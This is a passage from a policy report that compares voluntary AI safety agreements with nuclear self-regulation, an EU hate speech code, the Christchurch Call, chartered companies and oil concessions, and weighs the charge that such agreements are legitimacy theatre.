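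World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a poor grade from INPO can raise what a plant's operator pays the industry's collective insurer. During its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a blogger who harshly criticizes government nuclear regulation, writes that insuring a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of compensation after a serious accident at any plant, which gives each company a financial reason to care how the others behave.

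A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also backs INPO. The NRC has a legal duty to verify that operators follow federal rules and can shut down a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks losing its income.

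American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. Running time measures reliability more directly than safety. The two are related because a plant with frequent faults spends more time shut down, but a plant could also run constantly because its managers were postponing repairs.

INPO's contribution also can't be separated from that of the NRC, which tightened its rules after the accident. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* when explaining why they studied the chemical industry, where many companies did not join the self-regulation program.

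AI developers would find the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hard to copy. King and Lenox point out that it had few members and that regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost little by sharing what it knew. AI developers compete fiercely, and a technique for controlling a model may also make it a better product, so sharing the technique could help a competitor. Nuclear operators also need a government licence, but American AI developers do not. The co-chair of the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill praised INPO as a complement to government regulation but not a substitute for it.

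### The EU code on online hate speech

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a code of conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove content where necessary.

The European Commission had civil society groups and a few public bodies test whether the companies kept their promise. For about six weeks in each monitoring round, these groups reported posts they considered illegal and recorded how the companies responded. In the seventh round, described in the Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), 36 organizations from 21 countries sent 3,634 reports. The table gives the percentage of reported content that three of the original signatories removed.

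| Results published | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

Removal rates rose quickly once the Commission began publishing them by company. Large platforms also came under pressure from a law Germany passed in 2017, which threatened them with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to deal with complaints about illegal content. These figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the code.

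Some of the gains later disappeared. Across all monitored companies, the average removal rate fell from 71% in 2020 to 63.6% in 2022, and the share of reports reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4% to 64.4%. Every company, including Twitter at 54.3%, still met the code's target for speed, which was to review a majority of reports within 24 hours. That target had been useful in 2016 but was too low to prevent a decline.

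The removal rate is also an imperfect measure of compliance. Facebook disagreed with the monitors on 15.5% of the posts they reported in 2022, so a rate of 100% might have meant that it was deleting lawful speech. Companies' removal rate was also 25.4 percentage points higher for reports sent through a special channel for trusted organizations, so ordinary users could expect a lower rate than the averages suggest.

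On 20 January 2025, the European Commission brought a revised code on illegal hate speech into the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's binding law on online platforms. Following the code may now count as one way for a very large platform to meet its legal duty to reduce risks, according to the Commission's *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. If regular assessments show that a platform systematically fails to follow the code, regulators can encourage it to take further measures, as the Belgian regulator BIPT explains in its own *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

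Signing is still voluntary, but a very large platform that leaves must now show in some other way that it is managing the risk, and breaking the Act can cost it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew from a separate EU code on disinformation in 2023, when that code was still outside the Act, but it signed the revised code on hate speech.

### The Christchurch Call

Of the other cases, the Christchurch Call is the most similar to the Paris Call. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in Paris, and eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission adopted it. It contains "collective, voluntary commitments" to deal with terrorist and violent extremist content online.

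The organizers wrote the Christchurch Call quickly and with little outside involvement. Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that they had drafted it in private and met civil society groups only a day before its release, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call* (2019).

The Call set no numerical target, so its clearest results are new institutions. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* lists three protocols that let governments and companies alert one another and coordinate during an attack. None of these protocols existed in March 2019. The ministry also credits the Call with turning the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, into an independent organization with its own staff and funding.

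These protocols were tested in May 2022, when a gunman in Buffalo, New York, used Twitch to broadcast a racist attack. Twitch's owner, Amazon, had signed the Call. Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, whereas the Christchurch video had run for about 17 minutes. Copies still spread widely on other sites, and Twitch might have acted as quickly without the Call.

The protocols are encouraging for the Paris signatories, who are considering a similar alert system for AI incidents. But AI developers would often have to report their own mistakes, whereas platforms that warn others about a terrorist video are reporting someone else's crime.

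Independent evaluation of the Christchurch Call came late. Its civil society advisers published their first assessment, the Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023), more than four years after the launch, as a pilot covering only selected signatories. By then, according to AEI's *Online violent content after five years of the Christchurch Call*, the Call had expanded into research on algorithms and AI, and into broad aims such as protecting human rights online. Each addition makes it harder to say what would count as success.

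### What separated the better results from the worse?

A wider OECD review from 2003, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, drew on several new case studies. It found that the environmental effectiveness of such programmes was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low", meaning that what they achieved usually cost more than it needed to.

Later research on Responsible Care supports the OECD's view on pollution, but the fall in accidents shows that a voluntary programme can reduce harm when companies also benefit. Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work* adds that governments mostly use these programmes for pollutants they have not yet regulated and may have trouble getting the authority to regulate. In those cases, a modest improvement may be the best they can get.

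Four conditions help to explain the differences between the five cases.

Everyone could see the car makers' shortfall and the platforms' decline because both agreements included measurable targets, but nobody could say whether a company had kept the Christchurch Call as a whole. A target works better if each company has its own and if someone raises it as performance improves.

**Independent monitoring.** The National Academies compare industry associations that evaluate their own programmes to students who write and grade their own exams. The Academies add that people may also distrust a government's evaluation of an agreement it negotiated, since close cooperation can make officials too sympathetic to the industry. The failure of Responsible Care's certification suggests that the monitor also has to look at results.

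Economists expect companies to offer more when a law is likely. The car makers faced only a possible law, which took 11 years to arrive, while nuclear operators faced a regulator that could close a plant immediately.

The agreements differed in how much a company would lose by leaving. A nuclear operator that left INPO could lose its insurance, and a chemical company that left Responsible Care would lose its place in a trade association. A car maker that abandoned the 1998 promise would have lost very little.

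INPO is the only case that largely met all four conditions from early on, so it is impossible to tell which condition mattered most. The table applies the conditions to the main AI agreements, with INPO for comparison.

| Agreement | Measurable target | Independent monitoring | Credible threat | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes: plants receive grades against common standards | Mostly: inspectors come from the industry, but the NRC inspects too | Yes: the NRC can close a plant | Yes: insurance |
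| White House accord | Partly: five dated tasks, but no safety target | Partly: an auditor that the company chooses | Weak: the president opposes a federal law | None stated |
| Seoul commitments | Partly: each company sets its own thresholds | Partly: outside groups check published frameworks | Partly: some US states now require frameworks | None stated |
| Paris Call | No | Partly: outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Weak: it contains no penalties or deadlines | None stated |
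| US testing agreements | No | Yes, but most results are unpublished | Partly: export controls, which are separate from the agreements | Unclear: the government could retaliate |

None of the AI agreements fully meets more than one condition. The US testing agreements come closest to meeting the monitoring condition, because government specialists test the model itself instead of reading the company's procedures. But these agreements set no target, so a worrying test result does not count as a failure.

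INPO's reviews are as private as the audits under the White House accord, so an inspection can be useful without being public. But a nuclear operator's insurer uses INPO's grade, and the NRC can step in if the operator refuses to act, whereas an accord auditor reports only to the company's own directors. The signatories could move closer to the nuclear model by giving the full audit report to CAISSI and to any company that insures them against damage caused by their models. An insurer that charged more after a bad audit would give the directors a financial reason to fix the problem, even if the public never saw the report.

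## What do chartered companies and state concessions show?

States gained control of the trading and oil companies they had once bargained with, but this took decades and depended on leverage that most governments lack over AI developers. The British Parliament could refuse to renew the English East India Company's charter, and Iran and Libya could seize oil wells that the companies could not move. An AI developer has no charter to renew, and it can copy a model to another country within hours. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has more leverage than other governments.

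In one respect, these older bargains resemble today's AI agreements more than an industry programme such as Responsible Care does. A state and a company negotiated them directly, and each had something the other needed.

### What a charter gave a company

A charter was a grant from a ruler or legislature that created a company and gave it rights that nobody else had. Elizabeth I granted the English East India Company its first charter on 31 December 1600. It gave a group of London merchants a 15-year monopoly of English trade with Asia and the power to make rules for their members and staff. From 1661, Charles II also gave the company the power to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, build forts, raise troops and govern the people in its settlements.

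The Dutch East India Company had comparable powers from the start. Rival Dutch merchants had sent about 15 expeditions to Asia between 1594 and 1601 and were ruining one another's profits, so in 1602 the Dutch government pushed them into a single company. Its charter gave it a monopoly for 21 years and allowed it to sign treaties, build forts, and appoint governors, soldiers and judges in the name of the Dutch state.

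Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the English company had been a kind of government since the seventeenth century. Historians once described it as a trader that became a ruler almost by accident in the 1750s and 1760s. *Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr, 2019), a law article about technology companies, quotes Stern's remark that the company "did what early modern governments did", including collecting taxes, punishing criminals and waging war.

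*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, explains why rulers gave chartered companies so many public powers. European states wanted trade and power in distant places but lacked the money and administrators to pursue them directly, while a chartered company could raise private capital and pay for its own warships. The book argues that these companies declined once states could do the same work themselves, and once people came to think it improper for a private business to hold such powers.

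The states that granted these powers had little control over how the companies used them. By 1621, the Dutch company had conquered the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to enforce its monopoly on nutmeg. It killed, enslaved or drove out about 14,000 of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. The company went bankrupt in the 1790s, and the Dutch state took over its territories and its debts.

### How Parliament gained control of the English company

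The English company's relationship with the British state was a series of exchanges, and the table shows how the terms moved against the company.

| Year | What the company or its shareholders got | What the state got |
|---|---|---|
| 1698 | A charter, for a rival company that later merged with the original one | A loan of £2 million |
| 1744 | 14 more years of monopoly | A loan of £1 million |
| 1767 | Continued control of Bengal's taxes | £400,000 a year |
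| 1773 | A loan of £1.4 million | The Regulating Act |
| 1784 | Control of its trade and most appointments | A board that could overrule it on government and war |
| 1813 | 20 more years of rule in India, and the monopoly of trade with China | An end to the monopoly of trade with India |
| 1833 | 20 more years of rule, and a guaranteed dividend | An end to all its trading |
| 1858 | Continued dividends | Direct rule of India |

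At first the company had the advantage because the state owed it money. Under the terms of 1698, Parliament could end the monopoly only by giving three years' notice and repaying the loan, which was difficult for a government often at war.

In 1765 the company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. This made it much more valuable, and the government demanded a share of the revenue. But military costs, mismanagement and a severe famine in Bengal left the company short of cash, and in 1772 it had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament responded by setting up two committees of inquiry, which obtained the company's accounts and letters and published damaging evidence about its officials.

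The company got its money in 1773, but Parliament also passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general and a council of four to run Bengal, named the first holders of these posts, and set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta. It required the directors in London to show ministers their correspondence from India about taxes, government and military affairs. The arrangement worked badly, partly because three hostile councillors could outvote the governor-general.

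In 1783, the politician Charles James Fox proposed to hand the East India Company's government of India to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and the British government fell. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 was a compromise the company could accept. A Board of Control, made up of ministers and other senior advisers to the king, could read and change the company's orders on government, war and taxation. The company kept its commerce and the valuable right to appoint people to jobs in India. California's SB 53 was also a milder law that passed after a stricter bill had failed.

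The charter now came up for renewal every 20 years. Each renewal gave the company's critics a date to prepare for, and merchants in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow campaigned for years to break the monopoly. They won access to India in 1813, when Parliament also declared the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territories. In 1833, Parliament ended the company's China monopoly and its remaining trade, leaving it purely an administrator. The 1853 renewal set no end date, so Parliament could end the arrangement at any time. It did so in 1858, after a major rebellion in India, and the Crown took over the company's territories and army.

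The process took 85 years from the Regulating Act. Its largest steps, in 1773 and 1858, followed disasters that the company had failed to prevent or had helped to cause. The people who suffered most had no part in the bargaining, because neither Parliament nor the company answered to Indians.

### Do AI developers resemble chartered companies?

Unlike chartered companies, AI developers have no territory and no delegated powers of government, such as the power to tax or raise an army. A chartered company's monopoly also came from its charter, so the state could end it by changing the charter. An AI developer's lead over its competitors comes from its staff, computing power and research, which a government cannot take away by letting an agreement expire.

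Chartered companies and AI developers are more alike in holding information that governments lack. In 1772, ministers depended on the East India Company for most of their information about Bengal, just as governments depend on developers for information about unreleased models. Parliament responded by compelling the company to disclose information, then by creating a board that could act on it. The AI testing agreements give governments some information about unreleased models, but no power to compel disclosure or to act on what they learn.

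A developer's knowledge can also make it hard to replace. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy*, an opinion article on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, suggests that if Anthropic's systems were superior, American leaders might decide they could not do without them. But OpenAI announced a defence deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, which suggests that no single developer had that much power in February 2026. The government would be in a weaker position if one company moved well ahead of the others.

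The most useful feature to borrow from the charters is the renewal date. The White House accord never expires, so signatories never have to defend their records to renew it. A government could instead offer a two-year agreement that gives the company something valuable, such as access to classified information about threats. Before renewing it, the government or a legislature could hold a public inquiry into what the company had done. Journalists, competitors and safety groups would then have a date to prepare for, as the merchants of Liverpool had in 1813. This would work only if the company wanted the benefit enough to seek renewal.

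From 1767, the company paid the British government £400,000 a year, which gave the government a financial interest in taxes from Bengal. According to Computerworld's Danish report *Presset OpenAI i opsigtsvækkende forslag* (2026), OpenAI has responded to pressure from Washington by proposing to make the American state a part-owner. A stake could give the government better information and a vote, but the government would also lose money when it delayed one of OpenAI's products.

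### Why an agreement with a company is not a treaty

Twentieth-century oil companies usually worked under concessions, contracts in which a state lets a company exploit a resource for a fixed period in exchange for payments. Unlike a chartered company, the oil company was foreign to the state it contracted with, so if the state broke the contract, the company's home government might want to treat the breach as a wrong against itself.

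Britain tried to do so after Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, held a concession dated 29 April 1933. Iran had cancelled an earlier concession in 1932, and Britain had taken the dispute to the League of Nations. A League official helped arrange the talks that led to the 1933 concession, which provided for arbitration and limited Iran's right to change its terms.

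In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether it could hear Britain's complaint. Iran had recognized the court's authority only for disputes about treaties or conventions that Iran had accepted after September 1932, so Britain needed to find such a treaty.

Britain's main argument was that the 1933 concession had a "double character", being both a contract between Iran and the company and a treaty between Iran and Britain. It pointed out that the two governments had gone to the League, that the League had received the text of the concession, and that both governments had declared themselves satisfied. Britain argued that they had therefore reached a tacit agreement, even if they had signed nothing with each other.

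The court rejected this by nine votes to five. It called the document "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it, so Iran could not hold Britain to the company's obligations. Reporting the contract to the League did not turn it into a treaty, because Britain had gone there only to use its right of diplomatic protection, which lets a state take up a complaint on behalf of one of its nationals.

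Britain also tried to rely on Iran's 1934 treaty with Denmark. Older treaties, from 1857 and 1903, entitled British subjects to treatment as good as Iran gave anyone else, so Britain claimed the same protection as the Danes. The court answered that this claim depended on the older treaties, which fell outside Iran's consent.

The court ruled only that it had no authority to decide whether Iran had acted lawfully. The precedent is particularly clear because the British government owned most of the company's shares, and the court still did not treat Iran's contract with the company as an agreement with Britain. The dispute ended through politics. In 1953, Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had argued the case in person. The company returned the next year as part of an international consortium.

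The same reasoning applies to AI agreements. If Britain broke a promise in its memorandum with Anthropic, the United States could complain on Anthropic's behalf, but it could not accuse Britain of breaking a treaty with the United States. The Paris Call differs slightly because several states signed the same text. States can make binding agreements with one another even when companies sign too, but only if they intend to, and nothing in the Call's wording suggests they did.

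### When international law protects a contract

A state's contract with a company can still have some protection under international law. The leading example is *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), an arbitration over 14 concessions that two American oil companies had obtained between 1955 and 1968. In 1973 Libya nationalized 51% of the companies' assets under the concessions, and in 1974 it nationalized the rest. Libya refused to take part in the arbitration, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a single arbitrator, the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy.

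The concessions contained a stabilization clause, a promise by the state that later changes in its law will not affect the contract without the company's consent. Under clause 16, the companies' contractual rights could not change "except by agreement of both parties", and amendments to the petroleum regulations would not affect those rights unless the companies agreed.

Dupuy's reasoning had four steps:

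1. The parties had chosen to be governed by principles of Libyan law, read together with principles of international law, and both require people to keep their contracts.
2. This did not make the companies equivalent to states or the contracts equivalent to treaties. It gave the companies "specific international capacities", meaning that they could rely on international law to interpret and enforce these contracts.
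3. Every state has the right to nationalize property, but it also has the power to limit that right by making a promise to a foreign company.
4. Making such a promise is itself an exercise of sovereignty, so Libya could not use its sovereignty as an excuse for breaking it.

He ordered Libya to carry out the contracts. It never did, but later in 1977 it agreed to give the companies $152 million worth of crude oil over 15 months, and they ended the case.

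The award was controversial. Arbitrators in two other cases about the nationalizations declined to order Libya to restore the concessions and left the companies with claims for money. Paasivirta, in *Internationalization and Stabilization of Contracts versus State Sovereignty*, observes that scholars have argued much more about which law governs such contracts than about what that law requires. A strict stabilization clause can also harm the public by exempting a company from new safety or environmental rules for decades. Many newer clauses allow the rules to change but require the state to compensate the company for the cost.

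None of this helps a developer with an ordinary memorandum. Dupuy could protect the oil companies because their contracts were binding, specified the governing law and provided for arbitration, whereas Britain's memoranda with developers are explicitly not legally binding. The 2023 White House commitments were close to the opposite of a stabilization clause, because the companies expected their promises to end when regulation arrived. The proposed ten-year moratorium on American state AI laws would have given developers something more like stabilization, but it would have covered the whole industry, and Congress could have repealed it.

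### The obsolescing bargain

Companies wanted stabilization clauses because they knew their bargaining position would weaken. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, the state needs its money and skills, and the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has built wells and pipelines, it cannot take them away, and the state can demand better terms.

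Suppose an oil field costs $500 million to develop and then brings in revenue of $100 million a year for ten years, with running costs of $20 million a year. Ignoring interest, the company must keep at least $50 million a year to recover its investment, so before development the state can demand at most $30 million a year. Once the company has spent the $500 million, it will keep pumping as long as it covers its running costs, so the state can demand almost $80 million a year. A company that expects this will refuse to invest unless it trusts the state's promise not to raise its demands. A stabilization clause is meant to make that promise credible.

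Libya's concessions followed this pattern. The parties revised most of them by agreement in 1963, 1966, 1970 and 1971, before Libya stopped asking for consent in 1973.

Vernon's argument applies poorly to AI developers. A model's weights are a file, and a developer can serve customers in Britain from computers in another country, so Britain gains little leverage as Anthropic's business there grows. Knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly. Once an oil company had trained local engineers, the state could run the wells without it, but a government that fully understood last year's model would still need the developer's help with the next one. Similarly, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that American manufacturers in developing countries did not inevitably lose bargaining power as mining and oil companies did, and that fast-changing technology helped them keep it.

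Bargaining power can also shift toward the developer. When a government builds its services on one company's model, the government makes the investment that is hard to recover. Its staff learn to use the model, and its software and security checks depend on it. Britain could face this problem if the GOV.UK assistant that Anthropic is helping to build became essential. The government can reduce the risk by making sure another supplier's model can do the same job.

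Data centres are the main exception, since they are expensive and stay where the company builds them. A country that hosts many of them can tax them, regulate them or cut off their electricity. A government can also put pressure on a developer that needs customers in its country, without owning anything the developer has built. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) describes how a French court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to stop offering Nazi memorabilia to users in France. Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang called the demand naive, but the company removed the items after being threatened with heavy fines.

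### Are technology companies now diplomatic counterparts?

Some governments have begun to treat technology companies like foreign states. Denmark appointed the world's first technology ambassador, Casper Klynge, in 2017. Klynge told Reuters that the leading Silicon Valley companies carried more weight in the world than many countries, so Denmark needed diplomatic relations with them (*Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage*, 2017). The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* that the ambassador's office deals with companies "like any embassy".

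The companies were slower to see the need. Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018) reports that Klynge met "a wall of indifference" until scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data made the work seem more urgent. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* explains that the ambassador later moved to Copenhagen, partly to work more closely with other governments. A country of about six million people may gain more influence over Google by working with other European governments than by keeping an office near its headquarters.

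AI developers have since built up their own diplomatic staff. In August 2026, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer. In *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, Constantin (2026) links the job to the company's disputes over the Pentagon blacklist and export controls.

The most ambitious version of this idea came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in 2017 that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr interprets the phrase as claiming that the companies are on a par with governments and neutral among those governments.

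There is some evidence for parity between companies and states. Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users in 2018, more than the population of China. Companies also do work that people expect of governments. In 2014, several companies jointly removed hacking tools used by a Chinese state-linked group from more than 43,000 machines, without police help. But Eichensehr concludes that companies lack the main attributes of a state, because they have no territory, cannot lawfully use force and must obey the law wherever they operate.

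She also distinguishes modern technology companies from the East India Company. They try to serve the whole world instead of one nation, have continuing relationships with their users, and depend on attracting people, whereas the older companies often took what they wanted by force.

AI developers have a much weaker claim to neutrality than Microsoft had in 2017. Several sell to the American military, and the US government has asked to review their models before Britain does. Eichensehr argues that a company under a government's direct ownership or control could not plausibly claim parity or neutrality. She thought American companies risked regulation but not nationalization, so she did not foresee one offering the government an ownership stake.

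In *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*, Andrew Keane Woods, another law professor, rejects the comparison with states altogether, arguing that companies resist some governments on some issues when it suits their business. Apple, for example, refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, then built a data centre in China to comply with Chinese law. Woods calls this arbitrage, meaning that companies exploit differences between countries' rules. Arbitrage can make a law more expensive to enforce, but a determined state can always make a company choose between obeying and leaving the market.

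That objection is strongest for the United States and China. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic complied within hours. Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, said in Computerworld's *Det kommer USA's pludselige forbud mod udlændinges brug af AI-model* (2026) that AI was a geopolitical piece Europeans did not own, rather than a product they bought. Days later, the EU was discussing a special arrangement for European access with the US government, according to Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026).

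Woods's argument is weaker for smaller countries. Telling a developer to obey or leave is a poor threat if the country needs the model more than the developer needs the country's customers. Such a government may have final legal authority and still have to negotiate for a test result or a warning about an accident. Denmark's approach makes sense in those cases, even though Google and Anthropic are not states.

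## What is the case that these agreements are legitimacy theatre?

The charge of legitimacy theatre is that an agreement makes a company or government look responsible without changing what it does. Critics attacked the White House accord within hours of the signing, and a Common Dreams headline called it *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Because anyone can make this charge against any voluntary promise, a serious critic has to explain why organizations adopt policies they don't follow, and how an outsider could tell.

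### Why organizations adopt policies they do not follow

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organization's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from its daily work. They argued that organizations adopt much of this structure because society expects it. A company with a safety department looks modern and prudent, can raise money more easily and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

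Following such policies closely can get in the way of an organization's work, and strict inspection would expose where the two differ. Organizations therefore let their work diverge from their policies, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Its typical signs are vague goals, little data on results, and ceremonial inspections. In their example, hospitals promise to treat patients, not to cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

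Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Staff and outsiders assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job, and they overlook signs to the contrary. An agreement could therefore change nothing even if the safety staff at an AI company were all sincere.

The theory also predicts that decoupling is most likely where outsiders struggle to judge results. Buyers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught its graduates badly. AI models fall in between. Testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but few outsiders can judge whether a company's controls would catch a model that misbehaves once in a million sessions. The accord's internal controls, external auditor and board committee are familiar from corporate finance. Meyer and Rowan would expect companies to choose familiar forms, which may or may not work.

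### Legitimacy from participation and from results

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organization's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of its society. Because it is a perception, a company can have it without deserving it. Suchman described three kinds:

- Pragmatic legitimacy depends on the audience's self-interest. An investor may welcome the accord because it seems to reduce the risk of a scandal.
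- Moral legitimacy depends on approval. A voter may think that signing was the right thing to do.
- Cognitive legitimacy depends on people taking something for granted. If every developer has a safety auditor, people may stop asking what the auditors find.

Cognitive legitimacy would be the most valuable to a company whose controls did not work, because nobody would be checking.

Governments need legitimacy too, since they expect people to accept their decisions. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that reflect what the governed want, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that serve their interests. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process used to make decisions.

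The White House accord has some input legitimacy because voters elected the president who signed it, but Congress did not vote on it. Its process was weak, since the companies helped draft the text and nobody invited public comment. Its defenders therefore have to rely mainly on results, which can make an agreement legitimate only if people can see them. In Scharpf's terms, the charge of theatre is that companies and governments are claiming credit for results nobody has shown.

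### Ethics washing and audit washing

Researchers have made similar charges against AI companies for years. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. The company publishes its values while product plans and release schedules determine what it does. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that talking about "ethics" instead of politics can narrow the debate about what companies should be allowed to do.

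Much of this criticism responded to general statements of principle. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) counts more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics from 2017 and 2018 alone. It also summarizes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's warning about "ethics lobbying", in which companies use self-regulation to delay or weaken laws. The criticism applies less well to the dated tasks that followed the accord, because a company that has not hired an auditor by 31 December has clearly missed its deadline.

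Hiring an auditor could still be audit washing, in which an inadequate audit lends credibility to a system that doesn't work. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. The accord calls for independence, but each company sets the expectations and only its directors have to receive the findings. Such an assessment could fall short of the definition even if the auditor were honest and skilled.

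Legal requirements alone do not prevent legitimacy theatre. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites research showing that an audit can comply with that law and still assess bias incompletely. A badly designed standard can make the problem worse by certifying weak audits.

Some audits do have consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK's data protection regulator, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data. But an auditor hired under the accord cannot impose a penalty, so the case is better evidence for audits backed by legal power than for voluntary ones.

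### Have companies captured AI policy?

Regulatory capture is a stronger accusation than ethics washing because it concerns what governments do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest. Influence alone does not amount to capture, since companies often know things that officials need to learn.

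The study used 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
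| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for executives' expertise or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Some experts worried that companies' own policies and the 2023 White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. Most interviewees who discussed the content of future rules feared that the rules would be too weak or would never be made. Yet most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, even though the group included many critics of the industry. Wei and colleagues also note that self-regulation can often be beneficial. However, the interviews took place more than two years before the accord, and 17 conversations cannot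 show how common any practice is.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 ways companies can influence or evade regulation, including ethics washing, and looks for them in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, while the argument for self-regulation was comparatively rare.

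These numbers depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts had collected but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and cannot show that any of these practices changed a regulation. It is useful mainly as a list of practices to look for.

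### The argument in four steps

The case against the White House accord is strongest when its critics combine four facts about the agreement.

1. **The companies helped to write the terms.** Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it, according to Rugaber and colleagues.
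2. **Outsiders cannot see whether the companies comply.** This was already a problem in 2023. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, gave the public a way to check, although one aim of the commitments was to increase public trust. The accord does not include even that one.
3. **Signing earns credit at once.** CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) carried Trump's comparison with a constitution in its headline, before any company had carried out the four steps.
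4. **Failure costs little.** The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes.

Together, these facts mean that a signature reveals little about the company behind it. Suppose that signing earns goodwill worth 5, the promised work costs 10, and a company caught neglecting the work loses 20. A careful company would do the work anyway, so it gains 5 by signing. A careless company that signs and does nothing also gains 5, but risks losing 20. If the chance of exposure is 10%, its expected gain is 3, so both companies sign. A signature shows that a company is careful only if the chance of exposure is above 25%, because the careless company then does better by refusing.

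This argument shows only that the accord could be empty. Some of its steps are also disputable. The credit was limited, since the same CBS headline called the controls voluntary and Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Breaking the accord could also have more serious consequences than its text suggests if a company lied about it to investors or to California. The argument is weaker against testing agreements, because government specialists examine the model themselves, even if the public rarely sees what they find.

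### Who is absent from the negotiations?

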